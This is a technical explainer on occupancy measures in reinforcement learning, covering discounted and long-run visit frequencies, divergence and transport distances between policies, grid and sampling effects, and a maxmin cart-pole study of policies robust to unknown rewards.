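# Comparing learned, expert and robust control policies by the states they visit

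## What an occupancy measure records

An occupancy measure is a distribution that records how often a control policy visits each state. A state is everything about the controlled system at one moment that affects its next step, and a policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state. Occupancy measures are standard in control theory and in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains policies by reward. Researchers use them to compare policies, for instance to see whether a trained policy stays within the states an expert visits, or how wide a range of states it visits. In *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018) plotted the occupancy of several policies for a cart that balances a pole, including expert policies and policies that aimed for the best result in the worst case.

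### The task as a Markov decision process

The usual model of such a task is the Markov decision process. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines it by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a distribution over starting states. For the cart, the state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular velocity. These vary continuously, so a finite model of the cart is an approximation. The actions are a push to the left and a push to the right. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after a given action in a given state, and the reward is a number for each step, such as 1 while the pole stays up. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state are assumed to depend only on the current state and action.

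One run of a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states visited and actions taken. The policy's score is its expected discounted return, in which a reward received t steps into the run is multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward received ten steps into the run is multiplied by about a third.

The comparisons involve three kinds of policy. An expert policy, human or computed, supplies the demonstration. A learned policy is trained on rewards, demonstrations or both. A robust policy does as well as possible in the worst case over a stated set of possibilities. These kinds overlap. The robust policies in the cart experiment are also learned, since the algorithm uses expert behaviour.

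### Robustness to unknown rewards and to changed dynamics

The set of possibilities behind a robust policy can contain reward functions or transition probabilities, and the two lead to different problems.

Huang and colleagues worry that a designer will overlook something when writing the reward function, and that the trained policy will then do harm in that respect. They hold the transition probabilities fixed and let the reward vary over every function consistent with what is known. When an expert supplies that knowledge, a reward function is consistent if the expert's return under it is within a set margin of the best possible return. The maxmin policy maximises the lowest return over all the consistent functions.

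The paper's illustration has two routes and two candidate reward functions. The expert takes the top route, which earns 100 under one function and 70 under the other, while the bottom route earns 90 under both. With a margin of 25, both functions are consistent with the expert's choice, because the top route never earns more than 20 less than the best route. The maxmin policy, although learned from the expert, takes the bottom route because it guarantees 90, while the top route guarantees only 70.

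The second problem lets the dynamics vary, and this is what most authors mean by a robust Markov decision process. Engineers seldom know transition probabilities exactly, because they estimate them from a finite number of samples. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) starts from this difficulty. The remedy is to define a set containing all the probabilities the system might have and to optimise against the worst of them.

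Uncertain transition probabilities create difficulties that uncertain rewards do not. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, one action leads from the start to a good state with a reward of 1, and the other leads to a bad state with no reward. The next step always leads back to the start, and the decision-maker does not know which action leads to which state. Among policies that depend only on the current state, the best one chooses at random, and its worst-case return at γ = 0.9 is 2.37. A policy that also uses the first outcome can choose correctly from then on, which raises the worst-case return to 4.29. When the transitions are known and the rewards are uncertain, memory does not improve the worst-case return, provided that the set of candidate reward functions is closed, bounded and convex (it contains every mixture of its members). Grand-Clément also shows that for a general set of transition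 probabilities, even evaluating the worst case of a single given policy can be NP-hard, meaning that no fast general method is known.

A guarantee against errors in the reward therefore does not cover changes in the transition probabilities, or vice versa. The maxmin policy for the cart protects against a misjudged reward, but not against a heavier pole or a slippery track, which change the transition probabilities.

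### Three versions of the measure

The most direct occupancy measure comes from counting. Huang and colleagues divide the number of steps at which the cart appears at each location by the total number of steps, so the shares add up to one. Location is only one of the four numbers in the cart's state, so a plot of these shares combines visits at very different speeds and pole angles. Because the track is continuous, anyone counting visits must first divide it into intervals. The shares also vary from one batch of runs to the next because they come from a sample.

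Theoretical work mostly uses the discounted frequency instead. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of models of travel behaviour, define it for a state s and an action a as

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

where the sum runs over all steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. This is the state-action occupancy; adding it up over the actions gives the state occupancy d(s). The factor 1 − γ makes the whole sum to one. One way to picture the result is to imagine a run that stops after each step with probability 1 − γ: d(s, a) is then the chance that the last step before the stop finds the system in state s with action a.

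Grand-Clément omits the factor 1 − γ, so the frequencies add up to 1/(1 − γ), or 10 at γ = 0.9. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman, 2022) also uses expected discounted visits without the factor. For a trip that ends, Tran and colleagues use a plain expected count of visits per trip. Multiplying this count by the number of travellers gives a traffic flow. They warn against mixing these units, and the same warning applies to charts that compare the occupancies of different policies.

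The long-run frequency omits the discount. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, average the probability of each state-action pair over the first t steps and let t grow. They consider policies that apply the same rule at every step. If the system settles into a single recurring group of states under every such policy, the average for each policy converges to a limit that does not depend on the starting state. The limit's distribution over states is the stationary distribution, which another step of the process leaves unchanged. If a policy's rule changes over time, the average may not converge. For example, if a policy holds the cart at the centre for ten steps, at the edge for a hundred, at the centre for a thousand and so on, the share of steps spent in each place keeps swinging and never settles.

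### The flow equation

Visits to one state feed visits to the next, and this ties the discounted frequencies together. For every state s′,

d(s′) = (1 − γ) p₀(s′) + γ Σ P(s, a, s′) d(s, a).

Here p₀(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, P(s, a, s′) is the probability of moving to s′ after action a in state s, and the sum runs over all state-action pairs. Visits to a state equal its initial mass plus the discounted arrivals from all states, including itself. The derivation in Grand-Clément's notes first separates the visit at step 0, which contributes the initial mass. It then writes the probability of each later visit as a sum over the possible state-action pairs one step earlier, and this one-step shift brings out a factor γ. In the long-run version, the initial-mass term disappears and visits equal arrivals.

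A cart with only two states, "centre" and "edge", shows the equation at work. Fix a policy, so that its choice of actions and the transition probabilities combine into plain odds of moving from state to state. From the centre the cart stays with probability 0.9 and moves to the edge with probability 0.1. From the edge it returns with probability 0.5 and otherwise stays. The run starts at the centre and γ is 0.9. The flow equations are then

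d(centre) = 0.1 + 0.9 × [0.9 d(centre) + 0.5 d(edge)]

d(edge) = 0.9 × [0.1 d(centre) + 0.5 d(edge)].

The second equation gives d(edge) = 0.1636 × d(centre). Since d(centre) and d(edge) add up to one, the discounted occupancy is 0.859 for the centre and 0.141 for the edge. In the long-run occupancy, departures from the centre must balance returns to it. This means 0.1 times the centre's share equals 0.5 times the edge's share, so the shares are 0.833 for the centre and 0.167 for the edge.

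The two results differ because the run begins at the centre and discounting favours the beginning. The probability of finding the cart at the edge is 0 at the start, 0.1 after one step, 0.14 after two and 0.156 after three, and it climbs towards 0.167. The discounted version puts about 41 per cent of its weight on the first five steps, when the edge is still rarer than it will become. The long-run version averages the start away. Starting the same cart at the edge reverses the effect:

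| Share of visits to the edge | Start at the centre | Start at the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share of the first 10 steps | 0.139 | 0.306 |
| Discounted, γ = 0.9 | 0.141 | 0.297 |
| Discounted, γ = 0.99 | 0.164 | 0.180 |
| Long-run | 0.167 | 0.167 |

All eight figures are for one policy under one set of dynamics. A difference between two policies' occupancies is therefore meaningful only if both use the same version, discount and starting states.

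### Rewards and costs as weighted sums

Any reward or cost that adds up step by step is a sum over the occupancy, with the expected reward for each state-action pair weighted by that pair's frequency. Suppose the reward for the two-state cart is 1 for each step at the centre and −2 for each step at the edge. With the discounted occupancy, the sum is 0.859 × 1 − 0.141 × 2 = 0.578, and dividing by 1 − γ gives a discounted return of 5.78. With the long-run occupancy, the sum is an average reward of 0.5 per step. Laroche and colleagues prove that the discounted occupancy also determines the return for policies with memory, provided the return exists.

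The maxmin problem of Huang and colleagues depends on this linearity. They describe each state by a short list of features, such as the type of terrain, and assume the reward is a weighted sum of these features with unknown weights. The occupancy then gives one discounted total per feature, and the policy's return is the sum of these totals, each multiplied by its weight. Changing the weights does not change a given policy's visits, so the algorithm can search for the best totals against the worst weights without re-estimating any visits.

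Unlike a change in rewards, a change in the dynamics alters how often a fixed policy visits each state, and it does so nonlinearly. If the two-state cart returns from the edge with probability q, its long-run share of time at the edge is 0.1/(0.1 + q). That share is 0.167 at q = 0.5 and 0.286 at q = 0.25. At the midpoint, q = 0.375, it is 0.211, which is below the average of the two. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives this difference between rewards and dynamics as the reason uncertain rewards make for a simpler optimisation problem than uncertain transitions. Grand-Clément therefore uses state-action frequencies for uncertain rewards but not for uncertain transitions, where the flow equations change with each candidate set of probabilities.

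Counted shares do not reflect the order of visits. A run that goes centre, centre, edge, edge has the same counts as one that goes centre, edge, centre, edge, although the first contains a longer unbroken stay at the edge. The discounted version distinguishes these two runs because earlier visits weigh more, but it still adds up visits without recording which ones belong to the same run. In an example from Laroche and colleagues, a policy that repeats one action a fixed number of times and then ends the run has the same discounted occupancy as a policy that ends the run at random, with a suitably chosen constant probability at each step. Policies with equal occupancies can therefore produce different trajectories, and a cost that depends on the length of a stay is not a weighted sum over the centre and edge states.

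Policies with the same total reward can behave differently. Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025) point out in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* that several robust policies can share the best worst-case return and still earn different returns under other dynamics. The occupancy measure records the visits that produce the total reward, so an engineer can see how much time the cart spends near the edge even if the reward function has no term for the edge.

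## Measures of a policy's range and of the difference between policies

A plot of occupancy shows where one policy spends its time, but comparing many policies, or following one policy through training, requires numbers. Some measure a policy's range, the set of states it visits with non-zero frequency, and others measure the difference between two policies' occupancies. Each reduces a distribution to one number, so two policies can have similar values on one measure and very different values on another.

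A track of five cells, numbered from left to right, shows how this happens. An expert policy spends these fractions of its time in the five cells: (0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1). A learned policy's fractions are (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0), the expert's pattern moved one cell to the left. Suppose the track ends at cell 1, so that cell is the hazard set (the states that count as unsafe). The learned policy then spends a tenth of its time in the hazard set, while the expert spends none.

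### The range of one policy

The simplest measure is the number of cells with d(c) > 0, where d(c) is the share of visits to cell c. Coverage is this number divided by the total number of cells. Both policies visit four of the five cells, so both have 80 per cent coverage. A cell that a policy enters once in a thousand steps adds as much to the count as a cell where it spends half its time, and the count does not depend on which cells the policy visits.

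Coverage can also describe how much of a task an algorithm tried while learning. *Domain-Driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (Gaur, Deshkar and colleagues, 2025) ranks eight algorithms that learned when to impose lockdowns and vaccination drives in a simulated epidemic. Coverage during training was one of five measures in the ranking, and higher coverage counted as better. In the scenario with plentiful high-quality masks, however, the algorithm with the highest coverage, 31 per cent, never reached the best end state in its test runs, while two algorithms with only 11 per cent always did. These results are a reason not to use coverage alone. Coverage also counts visits made during training, many of which the finished policy may never repeat.

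Width is the distance between the lowest and highest values that a policy reaches on one coordinate, max x − min x. The expert ranges from cell 2 to cell 5 and the learned policy from cell 1 to cell 4, so both have a width of three cells. Width is in the task's own units, so an engineer can compare it directly with the length of the track. But it depends only on the two most extreme visits. One stray visit can double it, and a policy that jumps between the two ends of the track without stopping in the middle has the largest possible width.

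State entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its visits:

H(d) = −Σ d(c) log d(c),

where the sum runs over the cells and unvisited cells contribute nothing. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero for a policy that stays in one cell and reaches its maximum, log 5 = 1.61 nats on this track, when all five cells get equal shares. Both policies in the example have an entropy of 1.19 nats. Raising e to that power gives 3.3, the number of equally visited cells that would have the same entropy. Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, analyse training methods that add this quantity to the reward.

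Entropy depends on the sizes of the shares, not on which cells they belong to. Both policies have two shares of 0.1 and two of 0.4, so their entropies are equal, whichever cell is the hazard. A measure has to compare the two policies cell by cell to distinguish them.

### The difference between two policies

Comparing policies by the actions they choose can mislead about how much the states they visit differ. *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit* (Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki, 2020) shows this with small grid worlds. In one, two policies choose nearly the same actions everywhere, but a different choice at a doorway keeps one of them out of half the world, so the action-based distance is small despite a large difference in the states visited. In another, random disturbances grow until both policies drift aimlessly and visit similar states, although their intended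 actions differ as much as before.

**Total variation** compares visits directly. For the expert's shares p and the learned policy's shares q, it is

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(c) − q(c)|.

In the example the total variation is 0.4, so 40 per cent of one policy's visits would have to move to match the other's occupancy. Total variation is also the largest difference between the two policies' shares for any group of cells. Here that group is cells 1 and 2, which together hold half of the learned policy's visits and a tenth of the expert's. A total variation of 0.01 would therefore guarantee that the policies' shares of time in any hazard set differ by at most 0.01. Total variation does not depend on how far the visits have to move, so a policy that always sits in cell 2 is at a total variation of 1 from a policy that always sits in cell 3 and from one that always sits in cell 5.

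**Kullback-Leibler divergence** averages the logarithm of the ratio between the shares:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(c) log [q(c) / p(c)].

KL(q‖p) averages over the learned policy's visits and KL(p‖q) over the expert's, so the two generally differ. Here both are infinite, because the learned policy visits cell 1, which the expert never does, and only the expert visits cell 5. An infinite value shows that one policy has left the other's range, but not how often or how far. Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki preferred total variation for their grid comparisons because zero shares were so common.

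The Jensen-Shannon divergence removes the infinities by comparing each policy with the average of the two, m = (p + q)/2:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m).

For the five cells, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.17 nats, out of a maximum of 0.69. Ghasemi, Scope Crafts and colleagues (2020) chose this measure in *Multiple Plans are Better than One* to find sets of dissimilar policies with high reward, because it is symmetric and bounded.

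**Chi-squared divergence**, χ²(q‖p) = Σ [q(c) − p(c)]² / p(c), is also infinite in the example. If the expert instead makes a small share of its visits to cell 1, taken from cell 5, chi-squared divergence grows much faster than Kullback-Leibler divergence as that share shrinks. With a share of 0.001, KL(q‖p) is 0.88 and χ²(q‖p) is 11. With a share of 0.0001, KL(q‖p) is 1.11 and χ²(q‖p) is 101.

*From Relative Entropy to Minimax* (Gu, Mitra and Javidi, 2026) places these two divergences in one family. It compares a policy's visits with a target distribution using the ratio of the target share to the actual share. A parameter ρ sets how strongly the largest ratios count. At ρ = 1, maximising the paper's objective is the same as minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence. At ρ = 2, it is the same as minimising the average ratio, which equals chi-squared plus one when the target shares sum to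 one. As ρ grows, only the largest ratio matters. If the learned policy is the target, that ratio is 100 when the expert's share of cell 1 is 0.001, and 1,000 when the share is 0.0001. In a batch of 1,000 expert steps, the expected number of visits to the cell is 1 for the first share and 0.1 for the second, so the two are hard to distinguish from the data. For the same reason, the measures most sensitive to a rarely visited cell are the hardest to estimate.

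**Wasserstein distance**, also called optimal transport or earth mover's distance, takes account of how far the visits must move. Let T(i, j) be the share of visits that moves from cell i to cell j, and δ(i, j) the distance between the cells. Then

W₁(p, q) = min Σ T(i, j) δ(i, j),

where the minimum runs over all plans T that turn p into q. On a line there is a shortcut: add up the absolute differences between the cumulative shares. The expert's cumulative shares are 0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1, and the learned policy's are 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 1 and 1. The differences sum to 1, so the distance is one cell, exactly the shift between the two patterns.

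*Studying Exploration in RL* (Nkhumise, Basu and colleagues, 2025) uses this distance partly because it stays finite and informative when two ranges do not overlap. The paper also uses a known bound that connects the distance to reward. If the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance, the discounted returns of two policies differ by at most L × W₁ / (1 − γ). With a reward that changes by at most 1 per cell and γ = 0.9, the bound for the example is 10. The condition on the reward excludes sharp penalties. Carts one centimetre before and one centimetre past the end of the track are close in Wasserstein distance, but only the second has fallen off.

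Two small changes to the expert policy show what these measures miss. One moves 1 per cent of all visits from cell 2 to the hazard in cell 1, and the other moves 1 per cent from cell 2 to cell 3.

| Policy compared with the expert | Time in hazard | Entropy (nats) | Total variation | Wasserstein (cells) | KL from expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 10% | 1.19 | 0.40 | 1.00 | infinite |
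| Expert, 1% moved to cell 1 | 1% | 1.23 | 0.01 | 0.01 | infinite |
| Expert, 1% moved to cell 3 | 0% | 1.18 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0006 |

Total variation and Wasserstein distance are the same for both alterations, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite whether the policy spends 1 per cent or 10 per cent of its time in the hazard. An engineer who knows the hazard set can instead add up the share of time spent in each of its cells. The distances are more useful when nobody has a full list of hazards and the expert's behaviour is used in its place.

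### Grids, coordinates and sample sizes

All of these figures depend on the grid. If cell 1 is merged with cell 2 and cell 4 with cell 5, the expert's shares become (0.1, 0.4, 0.5) and the learned policy's (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). The Kullback-Leibler divergence drops from infinity to 0.64, and the hazard is now part of a cell that both policies visit. Total variation stays at 0.4 in this case, but merging cells can lower it, though never raise it. Splitting every cell into two equally visited halves adds log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the entropy even though behaviour has not changed, so entropies from different grids are not comparable.

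A finer grid reveals more detail but needs more data. The cart's state has four coordinates, so ten intervals on each give 10,000 cells. If a policy spread its visits evenly over all the cells, two batches of 1,000 independent visits from that policy would have an expected total variation distance of about 0.91, although the true distance is zero. With 100,000 visits in each batch, the expected distance would still be about 0.18. Successive states in a run resemble each other, so real runs contain less information than the same number of independent visits. Comparing two halves of one policy's runs shows roughly how much of a measured distance is noise.

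The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. Kanervisto and colleagues divided each coordinate into ten equal intervals and found that the method worked well in small tasks. On a simulated two-legged walker with 24 coordinates, where the full grid would have 10²⁴ cells, the method exhausted 64 gigabytes of memory.

Uneven cells save space, but they require a judgement about where detail matters. In the epidemic study, Gaur and colleagues divided each coordinate at 5, 10, 15 and 20 per cent and put everything above 20 per cent into one interval, because they expected few such situations. An outbreak with 25 per cent of the population in hospital therefore falls into the same interval as one with 90 per cent. This may be harmless in a coverage count, but it is a problem when comparing safety because the grid is coarsest for the most dangerous outbreaks.

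Dropping coordinates has the same effect as merging cells, so two policies can have a total variation of zero on position alone and still differ greatly in speed. Wasserstein distance also depends on the scale of each coordinate, and there is no natural way to equate a metre of position with a radian of pole angle. Nkhumise, Basu and colleagues recommend a distance that reflects the effort of moving between states. They count horizontal and vertical steps in their gridworlds, which allow only those moves, and use straight-line distance in Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must rock its way up a hill. The car's position spans about 1.8 units and its velocity about 0.14, so without rescaling, the distance would mostly reflect position.

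### Estimates without a grid

Nearest-neighbour methods estimate entropy directly from the sampled states. Where a policy spends much of its time, the samples lie close together, and where it seldom goes they lie far apart. If rᵢ is the distance from sample i to its k-th nearest neighbour, n the number of samples and D the number of coordinates, the estimate is

H ≈ (D/n) Σ log rᵢ + a constant,

where the constant depends on n, k and D. The result refers to a continuous density, so it can be negative, and it changes with the units. Measuring position in centimetres instead of metres adds log 100, or 4.6 nats.

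When the density is not especially smooth, the error of such an estimate shrinks roughly as n^(−1/D), so halving the error takes about 2ᴰ times the data. This is 16 times as many runs for the cart's four coordinates and about 17 million times as many for a walker with 24. Smoother densities allow faster rates. Ashlag and colleagues report a related difficulty in training, where the benefits of state entropy depend more on the number of runs than the benefits of randomising actions do.

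Another approach trains a classifier, or discriminator, to guess which of two policies produced a given state. With equal numbers of samples from each policy, the best possible discriminator outputs

D*(s) = q(s) / [q(s) + p(s)],

so that D*/(1 − D*) gives the ratio q(s)/p(s) without any estimate of the two densities separately. For the learned policy in the five-cell example, the best outputs are 1, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and the ratios are infinity, 4, 1, ¼ and 0. Averaging the logarithm of the ratio over the learned policy's visits gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence. An actual neural network seldom outputs exactly 1. If it outputs 0.99 in cell 1 and is otherwise perfect, the estimated divergence is 0.88 instead of infinity, and the one visit pattern the expert never shows becomes an ordinary-looking number. Kanervisto and colleagues trained one discriminator for each policy against all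 the others, to avoid training one for every pair, and found that it needed many runs before the distances settled.

In 2020 they proposed their own measure, the policy "supervector", which borrows an idea from speaker recognition. They pool the states that all the policies visit and fit a mixture of Gaussians (overlapping bell-shaped clusters) to them. For each policy, they then shift the centre of every cluster towards the nearby states that the policy visits. The shifted centres, joined into one list of numbers, form the supervector. The distance between two policies is a weighted sum of the squared differences between their centres, scaled by the spread of each cluster.

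They tested the method on five simulated control tasks, including the cart-pole, with 100 snapshots from each of three training runs per task. Supervectors with 64 clusters gave more stable distances from few runs than either the discriminators or a single Gaussian. They also measured how well each distance correlated with differences in return, but this is a limited test because policies with equal returns can behave differently. In a later comparison of roughly 30,000 policies, those produced by evolutionary algorithms covered a wide area of behaviours. Those produced by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that restricts the size of each update, formed narrow trails in the harder tasks.

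The way the centres move limits what supervectors can show about safety. A centre moves a fraction n/(n + r) of the way towards the policy's own states, where n is the number of visits near it and r is a setting. With r = 16 and four visits, it moves only a fifth of the way, so rare excursions barely change the supervector. Because the cluster weights are the same for every policy, two policies that visit the same places often enough, but in different proportions, can have nearly the same supervector. A failure too rare to appear in the sampled runs is missing from every estimate, whether or not it uses a grid.

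### Occupancy as a behaviour descriptor

Researchers also use occupancy to search for policies that behave differently from one another, as Ghasemi and colleagues did in 2020. Two methods from 2025 use it in quality-diversity algorithms, which sort policies into niches by a "behaviour descriptor" and archive the best policy in each niche. Designers usually write the descriptor by hand, using their knowledge of the task. For a walking robot, it might be the share of time each foot touches the ground. An occupancy measure can serve as the descriptor without such task knowledge.

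Feiden and Garcke (2025), in *Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Through the Occupancy Measure*, describe a policy by counting the state-action pairs it visits. They divide the space of states and actions into 501 cells by placing 501 centres and assigning each visited pair to the nearest one. The shares of pairs in the 501 cells, taken from a single run, determine which of 1,001 niches the policy belongs to. The number of cells stays the same however many coordinates the task has, but the cells are larger in larger tasks.

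Feiden and Garcke tested whether a search using the descriptor could solve tasks with misleading dead ends, with ten attempts at each task. In a maze for a moving point, the occupancy descriptor and a hand-written one succeeded all ten times, a descriptor made of ten snapshots along the run succeeded four times, and random assignment to niches succeeded twice. In a maze for a four-legged robot, the occupancy descriptor succeeded eight times, the hand-written one nine, the snapshots seven and random assignment five. All four methods succeeded every time in the other two tasks. The evidence for an advantage over snapshots therefore comes from one maze. The experiment also tests whether the descriptor helps a search, not whether its distances are accurate. Feiden and Garcke suggest that Wasserstein distance might be a more efficient way to assign niches.

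Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *AutoQD*, replace the cells with a smooth comparison called maximum mean discrepancy. For cells i and j it is

MMD² = Σᵢ Σⱼ [p(i) − q(i)] [p(j) − q(j)] exp(−δ(i, j)² / 2σ²),

where the width σ sets how near two states must be to count as similar. In the five-cell example, the discrepancy is 0.50 with a width of one cell and 0.10 with a width of ten cells. A large width makes the whole track look like one place. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis kept the width fixed during training and name this as a limitation.

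AutoQD applies a set of random cosine functions to every visited state-action pair and averages the results with the usual discount. The distance between two policies' averages approximates the discrepancy between them. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis prove that the error falls with more samples and cosine functions, and that the number of functions needs to grow only linearly with the number of coordinates, a far milder requirement than that for nearest-neighbour entropy. AutoQD then compresses the averages into a few numbers, giving policies with higher returns more influence, and uses these numbers as the descriptor.

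On six simulated control tasks, with three random seeds each, AutoQD beat five other methods on a score that adds up the returns of the best policies across hand-designed niches. On a four-legged robot, it scored about twice as high as a search that used the hand-written descriptor. Two tasks were exceptions on other measures of diversity. For a two-legged walker, AutoQD concentrated on the feet and missed gaits that lift the whole leg. For a running robot, it found many ways of sliding along with small joint movements, which differed in occupancy but were slow. The score measures the variety of a whole archive, and each policy in it may have a narrow range.

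### Distances along a training run

Nkhumise and colleagues apply Wasserstein distance to the history of a single policy as it learns. Every update changes the occupancy a little, so training traces a path from the initial policy to the final one. Their "effort of sequential learning" is the length of this path divided by the direct distance between its ends:

ESL = Σ W₁(dₖ, dₖ₊₁) / W₁(d₀, d_N),

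where dₖ is the occupancy after k updates and N the total number of updates. A value of 1 means that training took the shortest path. A companion measure, the "optimal movement ratio", is the share of the path's length that brought the policy closer to the optimal one.

They ran seven algorithm settings 40 times each in a 5-by-5 gridworld. With frequent rewards and predictable moves, PSRL, an algorithm that repeatedly acts on a sampled guess about the task, needed 34 updates on average, while soft actor-critic (SAC), a neural-network algorithm, needed 980. Yet PSRL's path was 23 times the direct distance and SAC's only 9 times. The number of updates is therefore a poor guide to how much behaviour changes during training. With Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of action values, the effort was lowest in the small grid with frequent rewards and highest in a 15-by-15 grid with sparse rewards,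 as expected if effort reflects difficulty.

Results often vary widely between runs. When moves became random, SAC's effort was 445, with a standard deviation of about 245. DQN, another neural-network algorithm, had an effort of 458, with a standard deviation of about 311. These figures cover only the runs that reached an optimal policy, which were 92 per cent of SAC's runs and 24 per cent of DQN's. For the other runs, the researchers measured the path to the final policy instead. The algorithms ranked in the same order, but all the values were higher.

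In Mountain Car, with five runs per algorithm, the path was 1,619 times the direct distance for SAC and 1,881 times for DDPG. For both, about half of the movement led towards the optimal policy, and this proportion rose sharply only near the end. Nkhumise and colleagues conclude that early updates explore without regard to improvement. Sampling error could account for part of this pattern. Even when a policy does not change, two batches of its runs are a small distance apart. Over more than 20,000 updates, these distances add up to a long path that leads towards the optimal policy about half the time. The researchers' bound on the expected error grows in proportion to the number of updates and shrinks with the square root of the number of runs per policy.

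Nkhumise and colleagues also argue that distance from the optimal policy suits robotics and other settings with safety constraints better than regret, the return lost relative to that policy. Two policies that earn the same reward by different routes can both have zero regret, even though the distance between their occupancies is not zero. Measuring distance would help most where the optimal policy is itself safe and its route matters as much as its return. The gridworld and Mountain Car experiments measure how efficiently algorithms learn, so they do not test whether a policy closer to the optimal one spends less time in a hazard set.

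## The cart-pole comparison of expert and maxmin policies

Huang and colleagues tested whether a learned policy avoids places that might be harmful. They put two blocks of unknown value on the cart's track, supplied one or two expert policies from simpler versions of the task, and plotted where the resulting maxmin policies moved the cart. The blocks changed only the reward and did not obstruct the cart, so the risk was misjudging the reward. According to *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), most earlier work on robust reinforcement learning assumed a known reward and uncertain dynamics, and Huang and colleagues' 2018 study is one of the exceptions.

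### Reward functions consistent with an expert

In the study's notation, the reward weights, one for each feature, form a list w, and each weight lies between −1 and 1. A policy's discounted feature totals form a list μ, so its return is w · μ. If μ_E stands for the expert's totals and ε for the margin, the weights w are consistent with the expert when

w · μ_E ≥ w · μ − ε for the totals μ of every possible policy.

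This condition contains infinitely many inequalities, so the algorithm tests candidate weights instead of listing the inequalities. For each candidate, it solves the task using the reward those weights define and compares the best return with the expert's. If the best policy's return exceeds the expert's by more than ε, the candidate is inconsistent, and that policy's inequality also rules out many other weights. Otherwise the candidate is consistent.

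An expert's visits to a feature limit how negative the feature's weight can be. Suppose the expert makes N discounted visits to a feature that it could have avoided without losing reward elsewhere. A weight below −ε/N would leave the expert more than ε short of the best policy, so the weight must be at least −ε/N. With ε = 0.5 and N = 10, the lowest possible weight is −0.05. If the feature is absent from the expert's environment, no policy there can visit it, so its weight can be as low as −1. If the feature is present but the expert stays away from it, the inequalities exclude large positive weights but allow the negative ones.

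The method can use several experts, even from different environments, provided the reward weights are the same everywhere. Each expert adds inequalities, so the set of consistent reward functions can shrink but not grow. In a workshop version of the paper, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that experts may contradict each other, in which case no reward function is consistent with all of them. They leave open both this problem and the case of rewards that are not weighted sums of features.

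The maxmin policy solves

max over μ of [min over consistent w of w · μ].

The all-zero weights are always consistent, because every policy then has a return of zero and the expert does as well as any other. The worst-case return therefore cannot exceed zero unless part of the reward is known in advance, such as a fixed reward for reaching a goal.

### Why maxmin differs from imitation

In the two-route example, the expert's route earns 100 or 70, depending on the reward function, and the other route earns 90 either way. Apprenticeship learning, which aims to do at least as well as the expert, can also be written as a maxmin problem, and a conference reviewer of the paper by Huang and colleagues asked why it would give a different answer. It does so because it compares each route's return with the expert's. The other route earns 10 less than the expert under one reward function and 20 more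 under the other, so its worst margin is −10. The expert's route has a margin of zero, so apprenticeship learning chooses it. The maxmin policy maximizes the guaranteed return, so it takes the other route, which guarantees 90 rather than 70.

The example works only if the two reward functions and their mixtures are the only candidates. If the all-zero function were also a candidate, both routes would have a worst-case return of zero, and the maxmin criterion would rank them equally.

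*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) compares similar objectives using a probability distribution over reward functions. One version of its method optimises for a high return in the worst 5 per cent of cases, and the other for a high margin over the demonstrator. In a grid where the demonstrator had visited only white cells, the version based on returns had to allow for reward functions that penalised white cells and penalised red cells only slightly more. Its returns varied less across reward functions, but the version based on margins stayed closer to the demonstrator's performance.

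### The follow-the-perturbed-leader algorithm

Huang and colleagues prove that an exact solution is possible in polynomial time, but their exact method is slow because it solves the task again and again within each step. For the experiments they used a faster method, follow-the-perturbed-leader. It treats the problem as a repeated game between an agent, which chooses policies, and an adversary, which chooses consistent weights. Both begin with an arbitrary choice. Each later round has four steps:

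1. Add up the weights that the adversary has chosen so far, and add a random number to each sum.
2. Solve the task with these sums as the reward. The solution is the agent's policy for the round.
3. Add up the feature totals of the agent's earlier policies, and add new random numbers.
4. Find the consistent weights that give these totals the lowest return. They are the adversary's choice for the round.

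After T rounds, the output is a mixture of all the agent's policies. Each run draws one policy uniformly at random and follows it to the end. The random numbers lie between 0 and k√T, where k is the number of features. They keep either side's choices from swinging with every small change in the sums, because the other side could exploit those swings.

With probability at least 1 − 2ξ, the mixture's worst-case return falls short of the true maxmin value by no more than

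k² (6 + 4√ln(1/ξ)) / √T.

Quadrupling the number of rounds halves this bound. For five features, 5,000 rounds and a probability of 90 per cent, the bound is 4.6. The proof treats each feature total as at most 1, the scale set by the factor 1 − γ. On this scale, if each step falls on exactly one type of terrain, the terrain part of the return lies between −1 and 1, so two policies can differ in it by at most 2. A bound of 4.6 is therefore uninformative, and lowering it to 0.1 would take about 10 million rounds. In practice the algorithm appeared to converge much sooner, after 325 rounds on a 50-by-50 grid with 25 features, which took about 55 minutes on an ordinary desktop computer.

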